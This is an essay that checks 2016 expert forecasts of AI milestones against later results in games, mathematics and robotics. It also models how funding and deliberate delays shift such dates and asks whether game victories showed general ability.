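The evidence for mathematics comes mainly from Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about the future of AI that checked its own forecasts in August. Several AI systems had just earned perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. In the preceding months, AI agents had also settled more than a dozen open research questions, with proofs or counterexamples that formal proof checkers verified. Systems that can do both can match the best undergraduates at the Putnam, about 25 years before the researchers' 2016 median forecast. The researchers had given this only a 10% chance of happening even by 2031.

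AI completed the theorem task about 40 years earlier than forecast. The blog's author hesitated over a similar forecast, that AI would write a paper fit for a top journal, because some readers doubted that AI could explain its results well enough. The survey task required theorems and proofs, not well-written papers. It did require the AI to choose the theorems itself, whereas many of the best-known results, including the Millennium Prize solution in September, answer questions that people had posed. A strict judge might wait for more evidence that AI can choose its own theorems, but the 2066 forecast would be accurate only if that evidence took decades to arrive.

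The researchers' most confident forecast, that programs would soon beat the best people at Angry Birds, was one of their worst. In the game, players knock down towers of blocks with a catapult, and an annual contest pits programs against people. Grace (2017) reported that respondents gave a 90% chance of success within six or ten years, depending on the wording of the question. *Atari early*, a later post by Grace, reported that the contest's website cited the survey as pressure to do better. Programs still hadn't beaten the best people when Alexander checked in June 2023, seven years after the survey. A program may have won since without attracting much attention, but the four-year forecast would still have been much too short.

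The survey's StarCraft II task required an AI to win at least half its games against the best players while seeing the game as a video of the screen. AlphaStar came closest, but Zhang and colleagues put it only among roughly the top 1,000 players on the European server. No program seems to have met the survey's conditions since.

General-purpose AI models have not yet written StarCraft programs as good as the best human-written ones. McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, gave language models an hour each to write a program that plays StarCraft: Brood War, an older game in the series. The best model's programs won only 7% of their games against three of the strongest programs written by people. This doesn't show how a well-funded attempt at StarCraft II would do against the best human players, because the models had only an hour and wrote programs for a different game.

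Assessments differ on whether AI has achieved the Atari task. Zhang and colleagues counted it as achieved in March 2020, when DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human benchmark. Levermore and Alexander both counted it as unmet three years later. The survey said "all Atari games", which could cover many more games than the benchmark does. In *Atari early*, Grace guessed that respondents had mostly meant games for the Atari 2600 console or something narrower, and that a leading lab could probably manage those within a year. If so, AI achieved this game task well before the forecast date.

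The survey also asked when AI would play a randomly chosen computer game as well as a human novice after less than ten minutes of practice, and the median answer was 2026. Recent results suggest that learning an unfamiliar game is still difficult for models that can do advanced mathematics. According to Planned Obsolescence, one of Anthropic's models finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 after several months, and a newer one finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours, close to what a ten-year-old might need. In the card game Slay the Spire, AI agents using purpose-built software won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty but none of 21 runs two levels higher.

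Laundry was the only physical task whose forecast date had passed when Alexander checked in 2023, and AI had not met it. The Lego and running forecasts were for mid-2026, so his check couldn't test them. One clear miss is too little evidence to say how far behind physical work as a whole has fallen.

The overall order was nevertheless badly wrong. Researchers gave AI a 90% chance of beating Angry Birds within ten years and a 5% chance of doing each of the two mathematical tasks, and AI had done both mathematical tasks by the deadline. If Angry Birds was still unbeaten by then, the average Brier score for those three forecasts is 0.87, close to the worst possible score of 1. These are the most extreme errors on the list, and scoring every forecast would give a better average, but researchers felt surest about these tasks.

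### Games first, general work later

A game that AI hasn't mastered is poor evidence that harder-looking work is safe from automation for long. In June 2023, the best people still beat AI at Angry Birds and StarCraft. On the simplest version of the ladder argument, machines master games before they do serious intellectual work, so research mathematics should have been far off. Three years later, AI was settling open questions in mathematics.

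The survey also shows that using errors about games to correct forecasts of other work can make those forecasts worse. Researchers were too optimistic about some games, expecting success at Angry Birds and StarCraft too early by factors of at least 1.75 and 1.4, but they were far too pessimistic about mathematics. Multiplying their Putnam forecast of 35 years by 1.4 gives 49 years and moves the date from 2051 to 2065, when the correct date was 2026 at the latest.

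Getting the order of tasks wrong matters especially for forecasts of HLMI. Because HLMI covers every task, its date depends on whichever one takes longest, so a forecaster has to know which tasks will be last. In 2016, mathematics looked like one of them. The median forecast for proving publishable theorems was 50 years, while the median for HLMI was only 40, even though HLMI includes proving theorems. Other ways of combining the answers remove this contradiction, but respondents plainly hadn't worked out their HLMI dates by asking which task would come last.

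Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey found no significant correlation between when researchers expected the narrow milestones and when they expected human-level machine intelligence. This suggests that they did not see the milestones as steps towards it. If they had, those who expected the milestones early should usually have expected human-level machine intelligence early as well.

Part of the ladder argument still holds, because some ordinary work has proved harder for AI than mathematics. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence made one easier and one harder forecast for the year in each of five areas. By August, AI progress was well ahead of the forecasts in mathematics, a little ahead in playing games, and only roughly on track in organising events. It was unclear whether an AI agent could plan a child's birthday party for about 20 guests from start to finish. Planning a wedding for 100,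 with caterers, photographers and a seating chart, was still far beyond what an agent could do. A person with no special training can plan either event, so these results fit Moravec's paradox better than they fit what researchers expected in 2016.

Narayanan's point about fast feedback explains much of this, but not all of it. An AI can use a proof checker to find out immediately whether an argument works, while a wedding planner may not learn that the caterer misunderstood until the wedding day. Angry Birds also gives an exact score after every attempt, yet programs were still losing to people long after the experts expected them to win.

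## Separating what was feasible from what someone chose to fund

Programs may have kept losing at Angry Birds because the game is hard for machines, or because no leading lab tried to win it. A forecaster can misjudge how hard a game is, or who will fund an attempt and when. The two mistakes can produce the same error ratio but have different implications for general AI, because companies spend far more on it than anyone has spent on a game.

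### A simple model

A program reaches a milestone when the task is feasible and somebody pays for the work. Each team has a starting date and needs a certain amount of time, which depends on its people, money and computers. The first team to finish sets the date:

milestone date = earliest, over all teams, of (starting date + time required with that team's resources)

Suppose that in 2010 a hobbyist starts work on an AI for a game and needs 15 years, so would finish in 2025. A university group starts in 2016 and needs six years, so would finish in 2022. A company with twenty researchers starts in 2018, needs two years and finishes first, in 2020.

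A forecaster in 2015 who judges the difficulty perfectly and knows about the hobbyist and the university's plans, but not about the company, would predict 2022. That is two years too late, an error ratio of 5 ÷ 7 = 0.7. If the company stays out and the university loses its grant, the hobbyist finishes first in 2025, and the same forecast, based on the same understanding of the game, is too early, with a ratio of 10 ÷ 7 = 1.4.

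The formula leaves out two complications. Teams that start later usually need less time, because they have cheaper computers and can copy published methods. More funding also doesn't always produce the missing idea, so a well-funded team may fail at something that a poorly funded one manages a few years later.

### What the programs took to build

The figures for Deep Blue below come mainly from *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999), written by Deep Blue's chip designer. The figures for the two Stratego programs come from *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), and those for Generals.io, an online strategy game, come from *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026).

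| Program | Who built it | Computing power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (chess) | A team at IBM | 480 custom chips, for playing | Beat Kasparov in 1997 |
| Zen (Go) | Reportedly one developer, Yoji Ojima | 26 processor cores, for playing | Reached 5-dan on KGS in 2011 |
| AlphaGo (Go) | 15 to 20 people at DeepMind | 1,202 ordinary and 176 graphics processors, for playing | Beat Fan Hui in 2015 |
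| DeepNash (Stratego) | Dozens of researchers at DeepMind | Millions of dollars' worth | Still below the best humans in 2022 |
| Ataraxos (Stratego) | Six academics | 16 graphics processors for a week and 4 for four days, for training | Beat a four-time world champion by August 2025 |
| Generals.io program | Three researchers | Four graphics processors for a week, for training | Beat the two strongest humans, reported in June 2026 |

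IBM began its effort to beat Kasparov in 1989 by hiring three members of the team behind Deep Thought, an earlier chess machine, according to the Computer History Museum's *Challenging the World Champion*. It succeeded eight years later, in 1997. By 2002, according to van den Herik, the best chess programs were about level with the human champion. If they would have reached that level without IBM's project, IBM's funding brought the milestone forward by roughly five years.

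Spending even more might not have helped much. Hsu wrote that IBM could have built a machine over a hundred times faster just by buying more of the same hardware. But Deep Blue had lost the 1996 match because Kasparov found gaps in its knowledge of chess, and the team decided to work on those before working on speed. In 1984, David Levy had similarly beaten the program Cray Blitz 4–0 by exploiting its weaknesses, although it was about as strong as he was.

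In Go, the contrast between one developer and DeepMind makes money look decisive. Computing power certainly mattered. When DeepMind tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, its rating ranged from about 2200, an amateur's level, to well over 3000, a professional's. The game-AI specialist Alex Champandard described a meeting of experts held about a year before the victory over Fan Hui became public. He said they generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go. A trend line based on hobbyists' work leaves out that possibility.

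But the small teams were improving quickly too. In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen, reportedly using neural networks, briefly ranked around 7-dan on KGS. One or two researchers at Facebook had raised their program by two or three ranks within months. In November 2016 a new version of Zen won one game of three against the top professional Cho Chikun, and in March 2017 it beat Iyama Yuta, another top professional, but lost to two others. In 2019 David Wu released KataGo, which he had trained on his employer's computers. It can beat the best humans.

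Zen's later versions and KataGo used ideas from DeepMind, so they don't show exactly what would have happened without it. Still, they suggest that DeepMind's money brought the milestone forward by perhaps one to three years. Rémi Coulom forecast a date eight years too late, so most of his error must have another cause, most likely that he underestimated neural networks.

The date of the poker milestone hardly depended on any single funder. In the winter of 2016–17, programs from two university-led groups beat professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em. Michael Bowling's group at the University of Alberta built DeepStack with Czech researchers, and Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon built Libratus. The DeepStack paper has ten authors and the Libratus paper two. If either group had lost its funding, the milestone would have come a few months later at most. When two teams finish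 together, the task has usually only just become feasible for teams of that size, although rivalry between them can also produce a close finish.

### Could more money have rescued the 1957 forecast?

Simon excused his chess prediction by saying he had expected a huge increase in effort that never came. We can use the model to test this. If a lack of funding explains the error, a computer champion should have been possible by 1967 with enough money.

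*Deep Blue*, IBM's history of the project, gives the speed of a 1962 MIT program as 1,100 positions a second and that of Deep Blue in 1997 as 200 million. Speed therefore rose about 180,000 times in 35 years, or one doubling every two years. Winning thirty years earlier, without fifteen of those doublings, would have taken about 32,000 times as much hardware, even if the machines could have shared the work perfectly. A hundredfold increase in spending would have made up for fewer than seven doublings, or about 13 of the 30 years.

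Hsu estimated that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what his chip did for one position, and Deep Blue searched nearly 40 billion positions for each move. The IBM 704, which ran one of the first chess programs in 1957, could carry out 42,000 instructions a second. It would have needed up to about 1,200 years to choose a single move the way Deep Blue did.

Better methods can replace a lot of hardware, so the best defence of Simon is that more researchers might have found them. For example, a program using quiescence search follows exchanges of pieces to the end instead of stopping halfway through. According to Hsu, this was worth four extra moves of look-ahead, two for each side, in an early measurement. Searching those moves in full would usually multiply the number of positions examined by up to a thousand, whereas quiescence search multiplies it by only two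 to four. But Deep Blue already used quiescence search and most of the other good ideas of the previous forty years, and it still needed its 480 chips. A well-funded effort in the 1960s would have had to find those ideas and then better ones that nobody had found by 1997.

So Simon and Newell mainly misjudged how hard chess was. Lack of money explains some of the thirty-year error, but the forecast would probably have been wrong by more than a decade even with a hundred times the spending.

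### Stratego and StarCraft

Stratego is the best evidence that money alone may not be enough to beat the best human players. DeepMind spent several years and millions of dollars on the game, and the best humans remained ahead. According to DeepMind (2022), Stratego is so difficult because a game often lasts hundreds of moves, and a player must make each one without knowing the ranks of the opposing pieces. The pieces can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways, while a Texas hold'em player has only 1,326 possible hands.

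Ataraxos then beat Pim Niemeijer, who has won more major titles than any other player, by 15 games to 1 with 4 draws. Training it cost a few thousand dollars. The computing for its main training run cost about one five-hundredth as much as for DeepMind's attempt. Cheaper chips can't explain most of that difference, because the program also played only a thirtieth as many practice games. Sokota and colleagues had found a better method. When a program learns a game of hidden information by playing itself, it tends to cycle through the same strategies. They prevented this by keeping the program's play close to random and making large changes to its strategy early on, then gradually relaxing that constraint and making smaller changes. They also trained a second network to guess the identities of hidden pieces, so that the program could look ahead.

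The Stratego milestone came within three years of 2022, so someone who reasoned that year that it must be decades away, because even DeepMind had failed, would have been badly wrong.

MIT News' *With most information hidden, the game Stratego had stumped AI—until now* records that the researchers showed Ataraxos at the Stratego world championship in August 2025, after the match with Niemeijer, but that Ars Technica did not report it until 1 October 2026. A forecaster who dates the milestone from the news report will be off by more than a year, which is a large error in a three-year forecast.

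StarCraft II is harder to interpret. DeepMind moved on after AlphaStar, and no program seems to have beaten the very best players since. Perhaps beating them is very difficult, or perhaps nobody with enough money wants to try. A result in Generals.io, another real-time strategy game with hidden information, gives some support to the second explanation. Straka and colleagues needed only four graphics processors for a week to train a program that beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18.

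Generals.io is much simpler than StarCraft, and the researchers wrote their own version, which runs at over 40 million frames a second on one graphics processor. The Ataraxos team also built a very fast simulator. StarCraft II is a complex commercial game, so researchers can't easily build a fast version of it. Small budgets seem to be most effective where a program can practise millions of games cheaply.

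### "Feasible" if a lab chose to do it

The 2016 survey was designed to keep funding out of the forecasts. It asked when a leading lab could do each task within a year, and told respondents to ignore whether any lab would choose to. In terms of the model, the answer is the first date on which the richest team would need less than a year.

It makes sense to ask researchers what is feasible, because they know more about algorithms than about company budgets. Their answers are hard to score, however, because a task may be feasible even if no program is known to have done it. Leading labs may not have tried it, or, as Levermore noted when scoring the forecasts in 2023, a lab may have succeeded without telling anyone. He counted a task as feasible only if someone had publicly done it, and allowed labs an extra year after the forecast date. He acknowledged that this probably undercounts feasible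 tasks.

The undercount could change how we judge the experts' accuracy. With Levermore's rounding, a 10% forecast adds 0.01 to the total of squared errors if the task wasn't feasible and 0.81 if it was. With 32 tasks, reclassifying one such task as feasible raises the Brier score by 0.025. Reclassifying two would raise it from 0.21 to 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time.

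The difference between what was feasible and what someone chose to fund could matter for 18 tasks, because the experts gave them a 10% chance and Levermore counted them as unmet. One was to beat the best Go players after far less practice than programs normally get. A lab has little to gain from that, so the lack of such a program by 2023 is weak evidence about whether a lab could have built one.

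Failed attempts are more informative when the team had plenty of resources. AlphaStar's result suggests that beating the best StarCraft II players wasn't feasible when DeepMind began, but it doesn't show whether a lab could have done it by 2021, the date the researchers gave. No leading lab is known to have made a serious attempt at Angry Birds. The error ratio of at least 1.75 for that game is correct if the forecast is judged by the date of a victory, but the survey asked when a victory would be feasible, and the forecast may have been right about that. Laundry folding is a better test because a robot that did it well would sell, which gives companies a reason to fund the work.

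A success that took few people and little compute can also show that a task was feasible earlier. If three researchers can master Generals.io in a week on four processors, a large lab could probably have done it some years before. This doesn't follow if the small team needed a new idea, as it did for Stratego.

### Money and general AI

General AI has many funders, so a lack of effort is less likely to make forecasts wrong. If one company gave up, general AI would be delayed only until the next company finished. The larger uncertainties are whether the whole industry can keep raising money and whether companies or governments will deliberately slow development.

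In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a general AI and how soon companies could afford it. Her well-known forecast, which centred on the 2050s, separated money from other causes of progress, so we can see which part was wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her assumptions, and those of Tom Davidson's 2023 update, with what happened from 2020 to 2025. Both forecasters expected effective computing power, which counts the amount of computing and how efficiently algorithms use it, to grow 3.6 times a year, but it grew 10.7 times a year. They were close on spending and the price of computing, but they expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. That one assumption accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. With the corrected figures,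 Davidson's model gives a date of 2030.

Predictions that companies will run out of money for larger training runs have a mixed record. By 2018, companies had been increasing the computing used in the largest runs more than tenfold a year. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* estimated that private companies could keep this up for only another 3.5 to 4.5 years, assuming none would spend more than about $20 billion on a single experiment. OpenAI argued that absolute limits were far away because the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. Growth continued between 2020 and 2025, but slowed to about 3.6 times a year.

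The sums are now much larger. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). Its revenue that quarter was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. The plan is more plausible than that ratio suggests, because revenue had grown by about 47% since the previous quarter, but growth had slowed from about 144% the quarter before. If sales stall, the company will have to borrow, find new investors or build less.

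The figures from 2020 to 2025 give a rough idea of how a financing limit would change a forecast. Suppose computing power stopped growing while algorithms kept improving threefold a year. Effective computing power would then grow a little under half as fast as before, and a target three years away would be about six and a half years away. The delay could be longer, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, or shorter if AI takes over more of the research.

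### Deliberate delay

No developer in the game record held a program back because winning might be dangerous. Error ratios from games therefore don't account for deliberate delay, and anyone who applies them to general AI has to adjust for it separately.

A delay at one company usually postpones AI capabilities by less than the length of the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. If a capability is dated by the first company to reach it, this delay changes the date only if Anthropic would have been first, and by at most its lead. If Anthropic were two weeks ahead of the next company, a six-week delay would postpone the capability by two weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in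 *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

A rule that binds every company is different, because the runner-up can't overtake a leader that waits. Amodei also proposed a law that would make leading labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If general AI were four such models away, the waits would delay it by eight months to a year, or less if the labs could do other useful work in the meantime.

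Some forecasters leave delay out. Lifland and colleagues, for example, assume no substantial deliberate slowdown when they give odds of AI that beats top experts before 2028. A reader who wants an overall probability has to estimate how likely a slowdown is and how likely such AI would be if one happened. Suppose the chance of such AI is 50% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 20%. The overall chance is then 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel weren't asked to assume there would be no slowdown, so their later dates presumably reflect whatever slowdown they expect. That may explain a little of the gap between 2027 and 2050.

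A forecast that assumes no slowdown has the same weakness as the survey's definition of "feasible". If governments impose a long pause in 2027 and the AI doesn't arrive, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was right. Forecasters could reduce the problem by stating in advance how much delay counts as substantial. A delay of two or three days shouldn't count, but a mandatory delay of a year probably should.

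## What game victories were taken to show about general ability

Even a perfect forecast of a game milestone doesn't help predict when general AI will arrive unless the winning program has an ability that is useful outside the game. Some of AI's founders thought a successful chess program would have one. In a 1958 article, Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

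Muehlhauser quotes a fuller account of this belief from a 1983 book by the AI scientist Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck. They wrote that the first AI researchers thought a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and expected to isolate these principles in chess as easily as anywhere else, then apply them to other work. Feigenbaum and McCorduck objected that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional, and many brilliant people play mediocre chess. Muehlhauser suggests that the belief encouraged some of the early optimism. If chess contained the principles of intelligence, Simon and Newell's forecast of a computer champion within ten years implied that general AI might follow soon after.

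### The first-step fallacy

Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticised early AI in his 1965 report, objected to counting every improvement in a program as progress towards general intelligence. He called this the first-step fallacy and credited the idea to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. He also quoted his brother Stuart, an engineer, who said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

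The comparison exposes a gap in the argument, but it doesn't show that first steps never lead to the goal. Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket rose only about 12 metres in 1926, lower than many trees, yet later rockets of the same kind reached the Moon. An observer who looked only at height would have had no reason to prefer the rocket to climbing a tree. Rockets were more promising because engineers could keep improving them, whereas the height of the tree limits even the best climber.

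People infer general ability from one skill because the inference is often right about other people. *Chess as THE prototypical problem for AI* (New Savanna, 2022) lists seven common errors in predicting AI. One, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks called "performance versus competence", is to make the same inference about a program. A person who can describe a photo of people playing frisbee can usually say what shape a frisbee is and whether you can eat it. In 2017, when Brooks was writing, a program could produce the same description without being able to answer either question. The article also describes chess as a very specialised domain that isn't typical of human thought.

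### What followed three victories

Before Deep Blue played Kasparov in 1997, Newsweek's cover called the match "The Brain's Last Stand". IBM made more practical claims, and its history of the project lists financial modelling, data mining and drug discovery as other uses for the machine's architecture. But Deep Blue was a supercomputer of a type IBM already sold, with 480 chess chips added. The chips could only generate and evaluate chess moves, and the part of the machine that was useful elsewhere had little to do with chess. IBM retired the machine after the match.

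John McCarthy had long compared chess in AI to the fruit fly in genetics, but he was disappointed by how computer chess developed. In a 1997 review in *Science*, he wrote that it had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing, which would have produced some science but mostly very fast flies.

IBM's next game-playing system, Watson, looked more promising because the quiz show *Jeopardy!* tests general knowledge in ordinary language. In February 2011 Watson beat two of the show's most successful players, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. It searched a large store of documents for possible answers, scored the evidence for each, and pressed the buzzer only if its confidence was high enough. IBM presented medicine as a natural next use. A doctor would describe a patient, and the system would search the medical literature and rank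 the possible diagnoses or treatments.

MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson-based adviser for cancer doctors, then shelved it without using it to treat patients, according to a 2016 University of Texas audit. The auditors mostly criticised how the hospital had handled the contracts and did not assess the technology, although people often cite the audit as proof that the technology failed. The evidence against another product, Watson for Oncology, is more direct. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect treatment advice. Doctors at a New York hospital had trained the system largely on a small number of invented cases instead of real patients' records. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its health business.

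A *Jeopardy!* clue has one accepted answer, and IBM could test every change to Watson on thousands of clues from past shows. In cancer care, specialists often disagree about the right treatment, patients' records are incomplete, and it can take years to learn whether a treatment worked. IBM also gave the Watson name to many products that had little in common with the quiz program, so the publicity spread to new fields more easily than the technology did.

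Plaat recalls that after AlphaGo's victory, audiences everywhere wanted AI researchers to tell them whether computers had finally become intelligent and what this meant for the future of the human race. DeepMind was more careful when it announced the win over Fan Hui. It described its methods as general-purpose and hoped to extend them one day to problems such as climate modelling and disease analysis.

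The methods did spread to other games. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026), DeepMind's own account of its games research, describes how AlphaGo Zero learned entirely by playing against itself, AlphaZero used one algorithm for chess, shogi and Go, and MuZero learned to play without knowing the rules. But AlphaZero still had to train a separate network for each game, and the one it trained for chess could not play Go.

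Moufarek and Bolton also write that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, built on this work. That is only loosely true. DeepMind brought its staff, money and experience of training large networks to the protein problem, but it didn't use most of what made AlphaGo distinctive. AlphaFold learned mainly from structures that biologists had already measured, and it didn't play against itself or search through possible moves.

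Even within Go, superhuman results meant less than most people had assumed. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program that can beat the best professionals. He slowly surrounded a large group of KataGo's stones while drawing its moves to other parts of the board, a plan that another program had found by probing KataGo for weaknesses. Pelrine said a person would easily have spotted the danger.

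### Why the skills stayed in the games

Programs such as AlphaGo relied on four conditions that most jobs don't meet:

| Condition | What it does for a game program | Does it hold in ordinary work? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rules that a computer can simulate | Lets the program see what each move leads to | Rarely. No simulator reliably predicts how a customer or a patient will react |
| A clear score | Shows the program which attempts to learn from | Sometimes. Code passes its tests or fails them, but managers disagree about what makes a good strategy |
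| Unlimited practice | Lets the program make millions of mistakes at little cost | Rarely. A lawyer can't argue the same case a thousand times |
| One fixed task | Means that what worked yesterday works today | Seldom. Tools, colleagues and goals change |

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. A professional who played five games a day for thirty years would play about 55,000, so the program played roughly 90 careers' worth.

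NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* explains that a program trained by trial and reward can become useless if someone shifts the colours or positions on the screen. Programs that plan ahead cope better with variety, but they need fast, accurate simulations, which even most modern video games can't provide. MuZero learned to plan without being given the rules, but it still needed an enormous number of practice games.

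Moufarek and Bolton concede that the real world "doesn't come with scores and rule books", but some work is more like a game than the rest. NYU Tandon reports the argument that programming is a kind of game, with clear rules, well-defined goals and immediate feedback from testing. These features help explain why AI got good at programming so early. Even programming isn't entirely like a game, because tests can't show whether the customer wanted something else.

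### From Go to mathematical proof

*Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski, June 2024) looked back on the victories and concluded that researchers were still "nowhere near" general AI. A month later, DeepMind announced that AlphaProof, a program built on ideas from its game research, had solved three of the five non-geometry problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

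AlphaProof treats proving a theorem much as AlphaZero treats chess. The position is whatever remains to be proved, a move is one step of the proof, and the program wins when it completes a proof that is accepted by Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. According to Rao (2026), in *The Curiously Playable Universe*, AlphaProof trained by trying to prove or disprove millions of statements, and the signal was unusually clean each time because a proof either checks or it doesn't. DeepMind described the system as inspired by AlphaZero in a paper published in *Nature* in November 2025.

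The method therefore transferred from Go to mathematics, although AlphaGo's trained network was useful only for Go. The transfer also required more than the game method. People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them. To give the program enough to practise on, a language model had translated ordinary mathematics problems into Lean, and language models did not come from game research.

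Rao argues that AlphaProof succeeded because people had already created in mathematics the conditions that games provide. Mathematicians had spent more than a century making their subject increasingly like a game, and had then built Mathlib, a huge library of definitions and proofs in Lean.

That explains AlphaProof well, but AI soon needed less of this help. In July 2025, reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six Olympiad problems in ordinary language, without Lean. Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering.

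The methods used to train reasoning models also come partly from work on games. In 2017 OpenAI published proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm for learning by trial and reward, which it had tested on simulated robots and 49 Atari games. OpenAI used a larger-scale version to train programs to play the team video game Dota 2, and later used the algorithm to train ChatGPT to give answers that people preferred. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with a simplified variant, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems and code that passed tests. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that this training had raised an early version's score on an American mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71%.

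Search did not transfer as easily. DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo had used to look ahead, but had trouble partly because a text can continue in far more ways than a chess game can. AlphaProof did use search, but in a formal language where a computer could check each step.

Work on games was only one source of reasoning models. Researchers also developed learning by reward for robots and control problems, and language models get most of their knowledge from text. But game victories did show something about general ability. Someone who concluded in March 2016 that AlphaGo's methods would matter far beyond Go was right. AlphaProof appeared eight years later and R1 nearly nine, so anyone who expected such results within two or three years was wrong.

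### Learning an unfamiliar game

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, thinks AI should be tested on many games instead of one. In *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016), he argued that an AI able to play almost any video game, and to create a wide variety of them, would be intelligent by any reasonable standard. In a paper published in early 2026, he and his colleagues argued that people still learn unfamiliar games much faster than AI does.

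They propose testing whether an AI can play and win the 100 most popular games on Steam, an online shop for computer games, or on Apple's App Store. The AI must have had no training on those games and may take only about as long as a person would. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes them as saying that researchers are "nowhere near solving and not even seriously attempting" this.

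Some of the paper's evidence concerns programs that learn by trial and reward. One such program, trained with a method that encourages exploration, needed about four million actions to finish a game, or roughly 37 hours of continuous play, while a person usually grasps even completely new mechanics in under ten. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it compares the time a program takes to finish a game with the time a person takes to understand how one works.

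The case against language models was stronger at the time. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for them that Togelius had helped to make from an older collection of games. In NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, he said that all of them failed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, but AInauten's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* notes that it played far more slowly than a person, made bizarre repeated mistakes and relied on custom software.

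Later results support Togelius's claim that AI gains little from practice. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) had three leading models play Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game about exploring a wilderness, up to 30 times each. The models had the rulebook, could take notes, and knew that only the last fifth of their attempts would count. They probably started better than many beginners would, but they barely improved, and all stayed far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21. They rarely tried different decks of cards, although the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest.

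A strategy guide raised the models' scores by only 2 to 3.5 points, though Epoch AI later found a larger effect with a more detailed guide. The comparison with people is incomplete, because the human figure comes from a single experienced player and nobody had measured how fast beginners improve. An experiment by Yingying Guo and colleagues partly fills that gap. *Guo ら* ("Guo and colleagues"; Fukai, 2026) reports that 32 students played 709 matches of three competitive games. Twenty-nine improved on the measure of good play for their game, mostly by replacing moves that brought an immediate gain with moves that helped them later. Four kinds of AI agent designed to improve themselves made only brief gains. They could reflect on their mistakes, but they couldn't use those reflections to make lasting changes in how they played.

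The claim that AI can't handle complex video games is out of date. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra completed the puzzle game Portal by itself for $571, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. The run took 23 hours and 38 minutes of real time but less than two hours on the game's clock (K.K., 2026, *AIモデル「GPT-6 Astra」が『Portal』をゲーム内時間2時間足らずで攻略*). Portal came out in 2007 and has many published walkthroughs, so the run didn't test whether the model could learn an unfamiliar game.

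*SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) controlled for familiarity by including some less famous games. AI agents were asked to finish levels as fast as possible, and could edit and replay a list of button presses up to 200 times. Their best runs, which took only 18% longer than the human record, were in SuperTux, a free game that the models had probably seen much less of in training than Super Mario. When the agents played Pokémon in real time, they took four to twelve times as long as the record holder to win the first badge. The record is a harsh comparison, since most people would be far slower too.

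Having an earlier run to work from seemed to hold some agents back. Fujinuma and colleagues gave agents a slow but successful run of one level to improve, and every agent finished within 12% of that run's time. Starting from scratch, five of six models found routes about four or five times faster than those they reached by editing the slow run.

The closest attempt so far at what Togelius asked for appeared on 1 December. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) describes an agent that sees only the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse. The agent finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077, a large role-playing game, in 23.7 hours. *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) gives the average player's time as about 27.3 hours. The agent also finished the main story of an expansion outside its training data and made hours of progress in other games it had never seen.

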